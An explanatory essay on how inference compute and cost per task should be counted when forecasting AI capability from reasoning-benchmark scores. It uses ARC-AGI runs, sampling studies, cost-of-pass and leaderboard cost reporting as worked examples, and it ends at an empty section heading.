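# Counting inference compute when forecasting from headline reasoning benchmark results

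## Why the same benchmark score can mean different things

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems, and a benchmark score is usually the percentage of those problems that a system gets right. The problems may come from school mathematics exams, bug reports on real software projects or books of visual puzzles. Forecasters use the scores because they are public and new ones are published almost weekly. But a score doesn't show how much computation the system used to reach it, and that amount can differ a hundredfold between runs of the same model. Forecasting when a capability will reach ordinary users therefore requires knowing both the score and the computation used.

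### Paying once and paying every time

Most of these systems are large language models, which read and write text in units called tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, so the token count is a convenient proxy for computation. It is a rough one, because a large model does more arithmetic per token than a small one.

A developer uses training compute once, to produce the model, and inference compute each time the model runs. The cost of training can therefore be spread over every user, while the cost of inference recurs with each new question. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, works through what happens when better performance comes from inference. After training, a developer can use its chips to run many copies of the new model at once. If good performance takes 100 times more inference compute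 per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. One advantage of inference compute is that users can use 1,000 times more of it on a hard mathematics problem than on an easy query, whereas scaling up training makes every query more expensive, including easy ones.

Inference compute can replace training compute to some extent. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models with the larger training runs needed about 111,000 inference tokens to score 70%, while models with a tenth of that training compute needed about 1.6 million, some fourteen times as many, to get the same score.

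### Buying a higher score from a fixed model

Suppose the model is finished and nobody may retrain it. Whoever runs it can still raise its score by spending more on each problem.

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to have the model write out more working before it answers. For a long time this helped little. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, notes that early models such as the original GPT-4 gained less and less as their chains of reasoning grew. Developers then added a stage of training that gives the model problems with checkable answers and rewards it when its final answer is right. In the published recipe for one such model, DeepSeek's R1, the intermediate steps receive no reward. Models trained this way, called reasoning models, write long chains of working that improve their answers. The first, OpenAI's o1, appeared in September 2024.

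Many reasoning models now have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much working the model may write. *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, a results page from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, shows the effect on a Chinese model from July 2026. On ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out the rule behind a few example grids, the model scored 46% at low effort, 56% at high and 61.4% at maximum.

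Another way to use more inference compute is repeated sampling. Language models pick their words partly at random, so an operator can ask the same question many times, collect different answers, and submit one. If a model has a chance *s* of solving a problem on each independent try, the chance that at least one of *n* tries is right is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds on 2% of tries has about an 87% chance of producing at least one right answer in 100 tries.

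Even if one of a model's many attempts is correct, someone still has to find it. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested this on tasks with and without an automatic checker. One task with a checker was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs that each come with tests a proper fix must pass. A model that fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt fixed 56% with 250 attempts, beating the single-attempt record of 43% at the time.

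Mathematics word problems usually lack such a checker. The operator can instead submit the most common answer or have a second model score the candidates. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of samples per problem from 100 to 10,000 on one set of mathematics problems, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. With voting or scoring used to pick the answer, the largest improvement in the share answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

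Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, explain that votes stall because they converge on whatever answer the model gives most often. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer will sometimes win a vote of five samples but almost never win a vote of a thousand. By their analysis, the vote settles within a few dozen samples, and on problems like this one, further samples can only make the result worse. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines a related weakness in checkers that make mistakes. Wrong answers that pass the checker look just like right ones, and drawing more samples doesn't help separate them.

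These choices can change a model's score substantially. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced o1, reports three results that could each be quoted as the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians. o1 averaged 74% with a single sample per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 samples, and 93% with the answer that a learned scoring function ranked highest among 1,000 samples.

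Operators can also run several agents (models that work in many steps and use tools) on one problem. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry in which independent agents write and test candidate programs in separate workspaces, and a refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the outputs. The entry scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard using four modest graphics chips for twelve hours, so running several agents need not be very expensive. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes between serial and parallel compute. One long attempt gives a model room to notice and repair a mistake, while many short attempts raise the odds that one of them works.

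A benchmark score depends on the harness as well as on spending, so a run that costs more can score lower. The harness is the software that manages a model's memory, tools and any repeated attempts during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two runs of one model on a set of unfamiliar games, both at maximum effort. The model scored 62.7% for $26,098 with ARC Prize's standard harness, and 98.6% for $17,332 with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning from one request to the next.

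### Why gains follow the logarithm of spending

When the model and harness stay fixed and only the budget grows, each tenfold increase usually adds about the same number of points, so score ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(cost). If a model scores 50% at $1 per task and 60% at $10, the formula predicts 70% at $100. The first ten-point gain costs an extra $9 per task, and the second costs an extra $90.

The reason is mostly that the problems in a benchmark differ enormously in how much computation they take. AISI looked for the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved each of 289 cybersecurity and software tasks. A task that takes a skilled person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. An agent can solve only the problems that fit within its token budget, so if the requirements are spread fairly evenly over the powers of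 ten, each tenfold increase in the budget brings about the same number of additional problems within reach. The same pattern holds for repeated sampling, since a problem that the model solves one time in ten needs about ten tries and one that it solves one time in a thousand needs about a thousand.

Developers tend to plot such results with cost on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies the cost by ten. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that these charts make the results look better than they are, because the line looks like steady progress while the cost grows exponentially. The essay adds that the line is typically straight only between scores of about 20% and 80%.

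Scores eventually level off as inference compute increases, since none can pass 100%, and many level off much lower. Some problems are out of a model's reach. In Brown and colleagues' sampling experiments, one family of small models solved none of a set of programming problems in 10,000 tries per problem. Longer reasoning can also stop helping. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two open models between 500 and 16,000 tokens per AIME problem and found that accuracy peaked at 12,000 and then fell. Those models were fairly small and from an older generation. Ruiloba Portilla found that newer models can generally use more tokens before their scores stop rising, though returns diminished for models from every release period.

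The point where scores start to level off also depends on the task. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that scores on easy school arithmetic flattened at moderate budgets, while scores on harder mathematics and science kept rising well beyond that. Feedback seems to matter at least as much as difficulty. AISI saw continued gains in software and cybersecurity, where an agent can run its code and see whether it works, but on HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. If scores are still rising when the test stops, the reported score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

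### The cost-score frontier

Since one model can have many scores, it helps to plot every result by score and cost per task (total spending divided by the number of tasks attempted). The example below shows four invented systems on an invented benchmark.

| System | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0.10 | 45% |
| B | $1 | 65% |
| C | $4 | 60% |
| D | $200 | 85% |

System C costs four times as much as B and scores lower, so a buyer who cares only about these two numbers has no reason to choose C. A is the cheapest, D has the highest score, and B has the highest score available for a few dollars. A, B and D form the cost-score frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on both cost and score at a given date. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots real systems this way, with a line joining each model's results at different effort settings.

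A news story about this benchmark would probably mention only D, but someone with $2 to spend on each task gets 65%. The frontier also depends on the date. Suppose a new system, E, scores 85% at $5 a task a year later. D then drops off the frontier, although its score and cost haven't changed, and the price of an 85% score (the lowest cost at which any available system reaches it) falls from $200 to $5.

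### Two opposite errors

Similar scores on ARC-AGI-1, the first of the ARC puzzle tests, have come at very different costs. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% at an estimated cost of $4,560 per task, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve a task. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, a model from July 2026, scored 89.0% at two cents per task.

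A forecaster in December 2024 had only the first of those results and could misjudge it in either direction. One error was to dismiss the result as having no practical meaning because nobody would pay thousands of dollars to solve a five-dollar puzzle. It was true that nobody would pay that much at the time, but prices of this kind can fall fast.

The opposite error was to treat a system that scored 87.5% in a demonstration as if it were already deployed for anyone who wanted it. At $4,560 a task, it was too expensive for all but the rare problem worth that much. The same error makes progress look faster than it was. OpenAI's scores on the test rose from 32% to 88% in about three months, but the new results also cost much more per task.

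A forecaster can recognise one of these errors and still lean towards the other. In January 2025, Forethought pointed out that the chart did not show three months of ordinary progress, because the most expensive o3 runs used over 1,000 times as much inference compute as the cheapest version of o1. Forethought then assumed that costs would fall about fourfold a year, and concluded that a thousandfold reduction would take about five years, though it stressed that the rate was uncertain. In under twenty months, a model with a slightly higher score was available at less than a hundred-thousandth of the price.

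## Finding out what was spent on a result

The $4,560-per-task figure for the o3 preview is an estimate. OpenAI never sold that model, so ARC Prize multiplied a token count by the price of a different model, and it has since changed which model's price it uses twice. Many of the costs a forecaster will find are estimates of this kind, and nearly all their uncertainty comes from the numbers being multiplied.

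### From tokens to the cost of a right answer

Providers usually charge one price for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher price for output tokens, which it writes. The working of a reasoning model counts as output. The cost of one attempt is then:

cost per attempt = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + extra charges

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, list o1 at $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. If o1 reads a problem of 1,000 tokens and writes 10,000 tokens, the input costs 1.5 cents and the output 60 cents. An operator who takes 64 such samples and chooses the answer by vote pays about $39, and the cost per task has to include all 64. Tools such as paid search add extra charges.

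Cost per task says nothing about how often the money buys a right answer. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), addressed to finance chiefs, warns that a model with cheaper tokens may need more attempts, more time or more human review. Erol and colleagues combine cost and success in one measure, which they call cost-of-pass:

cost-of-pass = expected cost of one attempt ÷ probability that an attempt succeeds

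If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *R*, independently of the others, the first success takes 1/*R* attempts on average. If each attempt costs $2 and succeeds one time in four, the cost-of-pass is $8. If the model never succeeds, the cost-of-pass is infinite. The measure also assumes that the buyer can recognise a right answer, and so knows when to stop paying.

Cost-of-pass applies to one problem at a time. For a whole benchmark, people usually divide total spending by the number of tasks solved, but this cost per solved task can mislead. The table below shows it for four models on the 2024 AIME, calculated from the average costs and scores that Erol and colleagues measured. The last column shows their figure for the average cost of solving a problem using either the model or a human expert at $20, whichever is cheaper for that problem.

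| Model | Cost per attempt | Score | Cost per solved task | Average cost with an expert available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | $0.0002 | 12.5% | $0.002 | $15.33 |
| GPT-4o | $0.01 | 14.6% | $0.07 | $14.01 |
| o1 | $0.52 | 72.5% | $0.72 | $2.85 |
| o3-mini | $0.02 | 77.1% | $0.03 | $2.03 |

The small Llama model has the lowest cost per solved task in the group because it solves a few easy problems for almost nothing. A buyer who needs all the problems solved still has to pay the expert for most of them, so cost per solved task is a fair comparison only between systems with similar scores.

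Extra samples also rarely pay for themselves by this measure. Voting among four samples costs four times as much as taking one, so the success rate would have to quadruple to break even. Erol and colleagues tried voting among three or four samples with models that had no reasoning training, and the lowest available cost-of-pass didn't fall on any of the six benchmarks they tested.

### The o3 preview, worked through

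In December 2024 ARC Prize tested the o3 preview on 100 unpublished ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, once with 6 samples per puzzle and once with 1,024. The costs below use $80 per million tokens, the price that ARC Prize now applies.

| Samples per task | Tokens | Score | Total cost | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33.5 million | 75.7% | $2,680 | $27 | $35 |
| 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% | $456,000 | $4,560 | $5,211 |

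Dividing the tokens by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both runs. The second run used more tokens because OpenAI collected 170 times as many answers, not because the model thought for longer on each one. The time per task rose only about elevenfold, from 1.3 to 13.8 minutes, so many of the samples must have run in parallel. Estimating the extra compute from running time would therefore understate it.

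The average of $5,211 per solved task hides how much the cost varied. The larger run cost $453,320 more than the smaller one and solved 11.8 more tasks, or about $38,000 for each extra task. A forecaster estimating when most of these puzzles will be cheap to solve should start from $35 per task, but for the hardest dozen the starting figure should be much closer to $38,000.

An operator who could reliably check answers could have spent less by running 1,024 samples only on the roughly 24 tasks that six samples left unsolved. That would have cost about $111,000 at the average rate, or $9,400 per extra task solved. But ARC puzzles come without an answer key, so the operator can't be sure which tasks need the extra samples.

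### Three prices for the same tokens

ARC Prize has never changed its token counts for these runs. Only the price per token has moved.

| Date of estimate | Model whose price ARC Prize borrowed | Price per million tokens | 6 samples, per task | 1,024 samples, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

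At first ARC Prize gave no cost for the larger run. Its note, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted at the time, gave only the run's compute, roughly 172 times that of the smaller run. The figure of about $3,400 comes from applying the $60 price to the larger run's tokens.

In March 2025 ARC Prize began basing its estimate on the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. This raised the estimate from about $3,000 a task to perhaps $30,000, according to a TechCrunch article reprinted by BusinessGhana. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, said o1-pro was the closer comparison because of how much inference compute it used. At the new price, even the smaller run would have cost about $20,100, over the $10,000 limit on ARC Prize's public leaderboard.

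Knoop may have counted some of the computation twice. ARC Prize's 5.7 billion tokens already include all 1,024 samples. If o1-pro's price was high because it covered extra computation that OpenAI didn't bill as tokens, then applying that price to every token makes the total too large.

The third price came from o3-pro, a version of o3 designed to think for longer, which OpenAI (2025) released that June. It is probably the best of the three, but it is still not the price of the model ARC Prize tested. OpenAI had confirmed in April 2025 that the o3 it released was a different model.

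ARC Prize missed a row when it made this last change. Its results table still lists $66,772 for the run with 6 samples on 400 public puzzles. That run used 111 million tokens, so the listed cost is about $600 per million, the o1-pro price. The other three rows work out at $80 per million. At that rate, this run cost about $8,900, or $22 a task instead of the $167 in the table.

Other people's work also repeats outdated figures. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) still put the larger run at about $3,000 a task in March 2026, three months after ARC Prize had revised its figure to $4,560. A cost estimated from a ratio rather than from token counts can also be wrong. In December 2024 Willison multiplied the $6,677 that ARC Prize then gave for the smaller public run by 172, and got $1.15 million for the larger public run. ARC Prize's table now shows that the larger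 run used only 86 times as many tokens, which would have cost $570,000 at the same price per token.

### What the list price leaves out

The list price a customer pays can be well above or below the provider's own cost of running the model. The gap is easier to judge for open-weight models, which are published so that any company can host them. Gundlach and colleagues expect competition among hosts to keep those prices close to the cost of the chips. A closed model has a single seller, which can take a large margin or sell at a loss. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of reaching a middling score on GPQA Diamond dropped suddenly for closed models, with no matching drop for open ones. They suspect that competition caused the drop, rather than better technology.

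The list price is the better guide to when outsiders will be able to repeat a result. The provider's own cost, which outsiders can rarely see, matters more for forecasting how often the developer can use the same method internally.

Caching makes a large difference to the cost of running an agent, which usually sends its whole history back to the model at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 5 million tokens, though only 100,000 of them are new. Providers can store the processed history and charge less for reading it again. If fresh input costs $2 per million tokens and cached input costs a tenth of that, the reading costs about $10 without caching and a little over $1 with it. Gundlach and colleagues count cached tokens separately for this reason, but many published totals combine cached and fresh tokens.

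Unreleased models have no list price. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents ten results from an internal version of its next major model, Astra. OpenAI wrote that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the rates for Sol, a different OpenAI model. This figure is a token count expressed in dollars, and Astra's own price could be several times higher or lower. OpenAI meant $2,000 as the total for all ten problems, an average of $200 each, but its wording led Willison (2026) to take it as the cost of each one.

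A token bill also omits the work that people did. For the ten advances, humans used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts. For OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a core team of three researchers spent two months on the final sprint, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* recounts that Google gave its Olympiad system good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on three quarters of ARC's public training puzzles.

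Some of this labour is a one-off cost, like training compute. Other work, such as writing up and checking each proof, recurs with each problem and belongs in the cost per task. If the tokens for a problem cost $200, a few days of a mathematician's time would easily cost more.

### Counting the failures

On a benchmark, everyone knows how many problems the system attempted. When a developer picks its own problems and publishes only the successes, readers may not learn about the failures or the money spent on them. Willison pointed out in August that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. A month later theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, passed on an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten results. If the rumour is true, and each failure cost as much as a success, the cost per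 solved problem was $10,000 rather than $200.

OpenAI disclosed more with its next release. On 6 October 2026 it posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so about 9% led to a publishable result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those tried. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days, which hardly changes these rates.

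OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports compute in hours rather than dollars, putting the average result at the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium subscription service. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. The range is wide because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many streams of text the system writes in parallel. One million tokens in three hours is about 93 a second, a plausible speed for a single stream, while 20 million is about 1,850 a second, which implies many streams.

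The three-hour average covers only the results, not the other 3,600 or so problems. If a failed problem used as much compute as a successful one, the whole project cost between $400,000 and $4 million. That is about $1,100 to $10,800 for each of the 372 problems with some progress, or $1,700 to $17,100 for each of the 234 full solutions. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so repeated tries probably don't add much to these figures. But the failures may well have cost more than the successes, since a model can stop once it has a proof and may otherwise go on until its budget runs out.

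A few results can also take far more compute than the average. The most celebrated item in the release was a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. OpenAI said that it did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean it used far more than three hours of compute. The average is a poor guide to how much compute the next result of that importance would need.

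Converting hours into dollars is risky in general, because an hour of one system's time can cost many times as much as an hour of another's. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took 10,000 agents 88 hours (880,000 agent-hours), according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest...* (2026). At the hourly rate implied by Leech and colleagues' conversion, the run would have cost between $29 million and $293 million, but TechSpot put the computing bill in the "millions". Perhaps the agents spent much of their time waiting, or OpenAI's own costs are far below its list prices.

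Results from ordinary benchmark runs can also omit failures. When ARC Prize tested the released o3 and the smaller o4-mini at high effort, the models often returned no answer. ARC Prize left those runs off its leaderboard, and *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* gives partial results that count the missing tasks as wrong. An evaluator who counted only the answered tasks would have reported a higher score. Ignoring the tokens spent on the unanswered tasks as well would have lowered the reported cost per solved task.

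Pressure for fuller disclosure is growing. Gundlach and colleagues want evaluators to publish the cost of every benchmark run. Shaw (2026) reports in *Openai Mathematics release spans 722 manuscripts across 372 families* that an advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI consulted before its October release, is pressing companies to disclose their prompts and compute costs.

### A checklist for undisclosed costs

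Until disclosure is routine, a forecaster can usually still get within a factor of ten or so of the true cost.

1. Search for a token count first. It holds good when prices change, and anyone can reprice it later. If there is only a dollar figure, find out which model's price and which date lie behind it.

2. Failing that, look for a limit in the test rules. Epoch AI stops each attempt at a question in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics, after 1,000,000 tokens. With a model that charges $60 per million output tokens, an attempt can't cost more than about $60.

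3. Use running time only as a last resort, and ask how many copies ran at once. For the 2025 Olympiad result, an OpenAI researcher said only that the model "thinks for hours", as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reports. One stream at 100 tokens a second writes 360,000 tokens an hour, but a thousand streams write 360 million.

4. Count the samples behind each submitted answer. A cost for one sample understates the cost of the score if the system chose among many.

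5. If the model has no price, borrow two. Take the developer's ordinary model and its most expensive one, and carry both results forward. For the o3 preview in March 2025 this would have given $3,420 to $34,200 a task, a range that contains the later estimate of $4,560.

6. Find the number of problems tried, including those that produced nothing. Results on a problem set chosen by outsiders are easier to use. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a set of research questions in mathematics, and judged that it had solved at least five. Even there, OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes solutions arriving over time as the model trained, so some problems took more than one try. If the number of problems tried is unknown, treat the cost per solved task as a minimum.

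7. List the human work, and separate what people did once from what they would have to repeat for each new task.

8. Write down the estimate as a range, with its date and the price used, and go back to the original page before relying on it again. The o3 figure moved tenfold within four months of the test.

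## Reading leaderboards that report cost

Some evaluators publish a cost beside every score on their leaderboards, which are public rankings of AI systems on a benchmark, so forecasters can skip most of the cost estimating. But the evaluators choose which runs to include, which prices to apply and which harness to use, and these choices can change how the systems rank.

### ARC Prize and its spending limits

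ARC Prize's chart plots each system's score against its cost per task. ARC Prize calculates the cost from public list prices, regardless of what the provider spends, and uses a single run instead of averaging several. If a model fails to finish the test, the remaining tasks count as wrong.

The best-known cost rule is ARC Prize's limit of $10,000 a run, which allows about $83 a task on a benchmark of 120 tasks. *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* paired the limit with a refund of only $2,500 to give entrants a reason to make their code cheaper. The limit can also hide costly demonstrations. The o3 preview's 87.5% run went so far over it that ARC Prize had to lift the limit for that test.

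ARC Prize's practice no longer matches its written cost limit. In June 2026, its leaderboard page still restricted the chart to systems that cost less than $10,000. Its testing policy of November 2026 still forbids any run above that amount on the semi-private tasks, the unpublished set it uses for commercial models. Yet in September it published twelve runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on that set, and the cheapest cost $17,332. Its article about those runs doesn't mention the limit.

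Entrants to the yearly competition get a far smaller compute budget. Their systems run offline on hardware supplied by the host, Kaggle, so they can't call commercial models. ARC Prize's leaderboard page values this budget at $50 for 120 tasks, or about $0.42 per task. The true figure is probably $0.21, because each run covers 240 tasks, according to Case and Danger in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives almost the same figure, $0.20, for the winning entry of 2025, which scored 24%.

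The table shows where each limit stood in late 2026.

| Limit | What it covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 per run | ARC Prize's own tests of commercial models | In the written policy, but all twelve Astra runs cost more |
| $10,000 and 12 hours per run | Systems that outsiders submit for verification | In the written policy |
| Four L4 graphics chips for 12 hours | Offline competition on ARC-AGI-2 | In use for the 2026 contest |
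| One RTX PRO 6000 graphics chip for 9 hours | Offline competition on ARC-AGI-3 | In use for the 2026 contest |

The hardware figures come from Frieder. For 2025, ARC Prize also set an efficiency target of about $2.50 a task for its Grand Prize, but the hardware limit already capped the cost at about a twelfth of that. Even so, the winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

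A competition entry's cost isn't quite comparable with a commercial model's, because the entry's cost is roughly the rent on some chips, while the commercial model's is a retail price that may include a large profit margin. Case and Danger's own program, which uses no neural network, solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 per task, which covers only 30 seconds of time on an ordinary processor.

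### Artificial Analysis and the smaller boards

Forecasters who want a broader measure than puzzles can use the Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into a single score. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the index, began in June to report the average cost, time and output tokens per task for every model. Each average is the total for a full run of the index divided by the number of tasks. The company also began to report cached input, which matters a lot for agents.

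The current version, 5.0.1, has nine benchmarks in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives each category a quarter of the score. But under the June definition, every task counts equally towards the average cost, so a benchmark with many tasks can dominate the cost without dominating the score.

The average cost per task can also be far from the cost of any actual task. Suppose an index has 900 short questions at 10 cents each and 100 long agent tasks at $10 each. The average is $1.09, a poor estimate for either kind of task. A forecaster who cares about long tasks should look for the cost of the relevant benchmark alone.

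In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis measured a cost per task of $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, $2.03 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5, according to DoiT, a cloud-services company. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. It scored 61, the same as Sol, but cost 75% more per task at maximum effort, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra was therefore not on the cost-score frontier. On ARC-AGI-3, however, Astra's score in the standard harness was eight times Sol's. Someone who followed only one of these boards would have had a very incomplete picture of Astra.

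Artificial Analysis changes the index often. Version 4.2, which has harder tasks, replaced 4.1 in early September, and version 5 has since replaced 4.2. A drop in cost per task between two versions may only reflect the change in tasks, so each figure needs its version number as well as its date.

Smaller leaderboards cover particular kinds of work. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists accuracy and cost for pairings of a model and an agent harness, so one model can appear several times with different costs. Aider Polyglot gives the total cost of 225 programming exercises in six languages. WeirdML gives the average cost per task on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, where the model writes code and has five rounds to improve it. To compare Aider's costs with WeirdML's, a forecaster has to divide Aider's total by 225, which makes a $45 run 20 cents per exercise.

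### Best score for a budget, lowest cost for a score

With any of these charts, a reader can either set a limit on cost per task and find the best score within it (a fixed-budget reading), or set a score and find the lowest cost of reaching it (a fixed-score reading).

The two can rank the same systems differently. The table compares two models on ARC-AGI-2 in mid-2026, using figures from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* and ARC Prize's results for DeepSeek.

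| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, maximum | 61.4% | $0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium | 71.7% | $2.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 72.1% | $2.74 |

On a budget of $3 per task, Opus scores highest, by almost 11 points. On a budget of $1, DeepSeek scores highest because no Opus run is that cheap. DeepSeek is also the better choice for a buyer who needs a score of 60%, at 1/42 of the price of the cheapest Opus run, but only Opus reaches 70%.

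Forecasting what the best system will score next December for under $1 a task requires comparing scores at a fixed budget, while forecasting when today's record will become cheap requires tracking the cost of reaching a fixed score. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* includes a chart of the second kind, which shows the cost per task of reaching several levels of capability over time.

The price of reaching a fixed score can depend heavily on which score is chosen. In the table, a 61% score costs $0.04 and a 62% score costs $1.68. The one-point difference in score means little, because with 120 tasks a score near 60% has a standard error of about 4.5 points (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 120). A different set of similar puzzles could easily have put DeepSeek ahead. DeepSeek's results also vary from run to run. It solved some public puzzles at high effort that it missed at maximum effort. It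 is safer to work out the price at several nearby scores and to distrust any trend that appears at only one of them.

Comparing scores at a fixed budget has a different weakness, because the leaderboard shows only the runs that somebody paid for. For $1 per puzzle, a buyer could run DeepSeek 25 times and take the most common answer. That might raise the score a little or not at all, but nobody has plotted the result. The best listed score within a budget is therefore a lower bound on the score that budget could buy.

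### GPT-6 Astra, where the better runs cost less

Both readings are easier when scores rise with spending, but the September results for GPT-6 Astra did not follow that pattern. ARC Prize ran the model on ARC-AGI-3 at six effort levels in each of two harnesses. The costs below are for whole runs.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, harness that preserves reasoning | Cost, standard harness | Cost, harness that preserves reasoning |
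|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

In the standard harness, maximum effort scored highest and cost the least. Medium effort cost 84% more and scored 24 points lower. This is probably because ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games, in which each move requires another response from the model. A model that thinks for longer costs more per move, but it needs fewer moves if it works out the rules sooner. At maximum effort in the second harness, Astra used about half as many moves per level as the typical human tester. The low-effort run in the standard harness doesn't fit this explanation well, since it was cheaper than the medium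 run and scored much lower.

For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of moves a human needed by the number the AI needed and squares the result, up to a maximum of 1, according to The Decoder. An agent that takes twice as many moves as the human scores 25% on that level. Extra moves therefore both lower the score and raise the cost. Because of this rule, a score of 62.7% isn't the share of games solved, so dividing the total cost by it doesn't give a cost per solved task.

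The harness mattered more than the effort setting, as OpenAI had also found with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The ARC Prize harness of the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping the reasoning and summarising the history instead. With both changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output tokens fell to a sixth.

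ARC Prize now publishes results for both kinds of harness. Its standard harness is the same for every provider and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses the provider's own memory management features. With the adapter, Astra reached 99.9% for $18,817. Of all twelve runs, only that one and the $17,332 run at maximum effort are on the cost-score frontier.

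Mixing the two harnesses produces false comparisons. When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. The Next Web, which had made the same comparison, later corrected it to 62.7% against 7.8%. The harness can also change which model ranks higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, evidently with adapters. In the standard harness, Fable leads by 81.2% to 70.3%, according to Faisal.

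The adapter result is the better starting point for forecasting what customers will be able to do, because any developer can switch on the same features. The standard harness is better for judging how much a model improved on its predecessor. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts that providers may use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

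### What the charts leave out

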